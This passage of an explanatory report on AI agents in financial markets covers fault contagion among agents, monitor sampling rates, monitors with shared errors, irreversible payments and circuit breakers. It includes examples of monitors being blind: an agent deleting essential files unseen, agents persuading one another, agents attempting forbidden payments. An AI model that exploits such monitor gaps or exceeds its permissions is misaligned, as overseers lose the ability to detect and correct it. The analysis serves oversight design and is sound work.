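They begin with a fault that spreads from one agent to others. If each agent has links to c others on average, and the fault crosses each link with probability q, the important number is β = cq. Below 1, the fault reaches only a few agents. Above 1, it can reach a share S of all agents, where S = 1 − e^(−βS):

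| β | Share of agents in a large outbreak |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Almost none |
| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |

This resembles the threshold in the selling loop, and a supervisor could in principle track β as agents gain new links. But agents can also persuade one another through ordinary messages. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, β is 0.8 for technical faults and 0.4 for persuasion. A monitor that covers only technical links would show 0.8, which looks safe, when the true figure is 1.2. The result also assumes that the links are random, that the fault starts with one agent and crosses each link independently, and that there are very many agents. The links among OpenAI's agents were far from random, because the agents shared a message board where one post could reach hundreds of them at once.

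A monitor must also take readings often enough to detect a problem in time. In another of their examples, a trading agent takes 20 seconds to drift past its limit. A monitor that takes a reading every tenth of a second detects the problem in about 3.5 seconds, but one that takes a reading every 30 seconds needs more than 17 minutes.

Extra monitors help less if they make the same mistakes, because shared errors do not average out, as with the traders that Ross and colleagues studied. If any two monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from one monitor to five reduces the variance of the average error by 40 per cent, but no number of monitors can reduce it by more than half. This limit applies to monitors that share errors, not to trading agents that share a model, although monitors built on one AI model could well share errors too. Shared errors make detection slower rather than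 impossible, but some failures are invisible to every monitor. For example, if every monitor counts how many files an agent deletes but none checks which files they are, the agent can switch from deleting temporary files to deleting essential ones without changing any reading.

### Events that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee's strongest result concerns irreversible events, such as a payment that nobody can recall. If these events occur at random at a rate of Λ per day, the probability of at least one in T days is:

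1 − e^(−ΛT)

If the chance of a failure is 1 in 1,000 per day, the probability of at least one failure over 250 days is 22 per cent. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this probability does not depend on how many monitors there are or how quickly someone responds to them. Removing some of the agents' permissions does reduce it. If that halves the daily rate, the probability falls to 12 per cent.

The theorem mainly assumes that the event takes no time, so nobody can interrupt it, and that monitoring and intervention do not change the rate at which such events occur. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so its scope depends on where they hold. If an agent usually tries several small forbidden payments before a large one, a monitor that blocks the agent after the first attempt lowers the rate of large ones. If a payment takes an hour to become final, someone can stop it.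 Nagaraj and Lee accept that a delay allows intervention, but they count building in the delay as prevention.

The theorem also concerns only the first event. A monitor can't recall the first wrong payment, but it may prevent the next 9,999.

Most market crashes consist of many trades over minutes or days, so they do not fit these assumptions. The exchanges even cancelled the most extreme trades of May 2010. The theorem is a good reason to limit in advance what a single agent can do, but it does not show that monitoring is useless against a selling loop.

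### Measuring agents' trades without seeing them

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) tested monitoring of this kind in a simulated market where AI agents manage clients' savings in 20 American shares, with prices based on returns from 1990 to 2022. Kohli showed that a total is enough to measure how similarly the agents trade, without collecting any client's data.

Each platform first rescales its clients' trades so that each client's trades average zero and have a variance of 1. If N agents' trades have an average correlation of ρ, then:

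variance of the total = N + N(N − 1)ρ

For 1,000 agents, the variance of the total is 1,000 if they trade independently and 300,700 if ρ is 0.3. The total typically swings by about 32 in the first case and 550 in the second. A supervisor can therefore calculate ρ from the variance of the total, without seeing anyone's trades. The platforms can combine their figures by a method like the cancelling random numbers described earlier, then add a little noise to protect individual clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the noise typically caused an error of 0.2 per cent in the measurement.

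But the correlation was a poor warning. Kohli measured several indicators in the first half of each of 240 simulated economies and used them to forecast severe market-wide selling in the second half. In the 80 economies that he had not used to fit the forecasts, correlation explained about 1 per cent of the variation. An index that combined market volatility, price impact and the size of swings in the agents' total trading explained 56 per cent.

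Agents with similar opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. Market-wide selling came from automatic rules, such as cutting risk when volatility rises. The danger barely showed in ordinary volatility, which was 19.5 per cent a year without agents and 19.7 per cent when agents managed 15 per cent of the market.

Kohli then tested a breaker that capped the agents' trading at 10 per cent of the day's volume once their trading passed 20 per cent. The breaker reduced the severe falls caused by the agents by 41 per cent when it used exact totals, and it worked equally well on noisy totals from 10 million clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the reduction was 24 per cent, and the noise triggered the breaker on many extra days. When agents also spread their trades over five days and used more varied risk limits, severe falls shrank by 63 per cent and the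 breaker was active on only 0.7 per cent of days.

These results complicate Nagaraj and Lee's main recommendation to limit dependence on any single AI model. In Kohli's simulation, dividing clients equally among ten providers made no measurable difference to market-wide selling. It did help when one provider's model was faulty. The resulting fall was 0.19 per cent with ten equal providers and 1.05 per cent when the faulty provider served 80 per cent of agents.

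Kohli's agents follow fixed rules rather than using language models, and no trader in the simulation anticipates their sales and buys in response. The index also uses the same price-impact formula as the simulated market, so it would probably do worse in a real market.

### Stopping a fall without knowing its cause

A circuit breaker does not require anyone to predict the cause of a failure. The five-second pause in E-mini trading responded to the shortage of buyers, so it could have worked whether the selling began with a large hedge, a false headline or a faulty program.

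The rarity of crashes is also less of a problem for a circuit breaker, because it halts trading only after a fall has begun. Suppose the price falls by 7 per cent on 1 day in 500, and half of these falls would become crashes if trading continued. Crashes would then be as rare as in the earlier example, but half of the halts would be useful, compared with under 2 per cent of the alarms in that example. But the market has already lost 7 per cent by the time trading stops. Kohli considers market-wide breakers necessary but says they act late.

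Someone must still choose what the breaker measures. In Wang and Saxena's simulated headline crashes, a pause based on a moving average never took effect. Breakers in different markets may also fail to work together. *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* (2020) notes that the futures exchange used its breaker in May 2010 while the New York Stock Exchange did not.

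Traders can also react to the circuit breaker itself. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule. Many observers thought the rule had created its own selling loop, as investors rushed to sell before the market closed.

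Slowing the market may cause less of a rush than closing it, and Krieger reports that David Leinweber of the Berkeley laboratory preferred slowing it. Regulators could also combine the two tools by having an alarm tighten a circuit breaker's limit for an hour. A false alarm would then do little harm on most days, because the price would not reach even the tighter limit.
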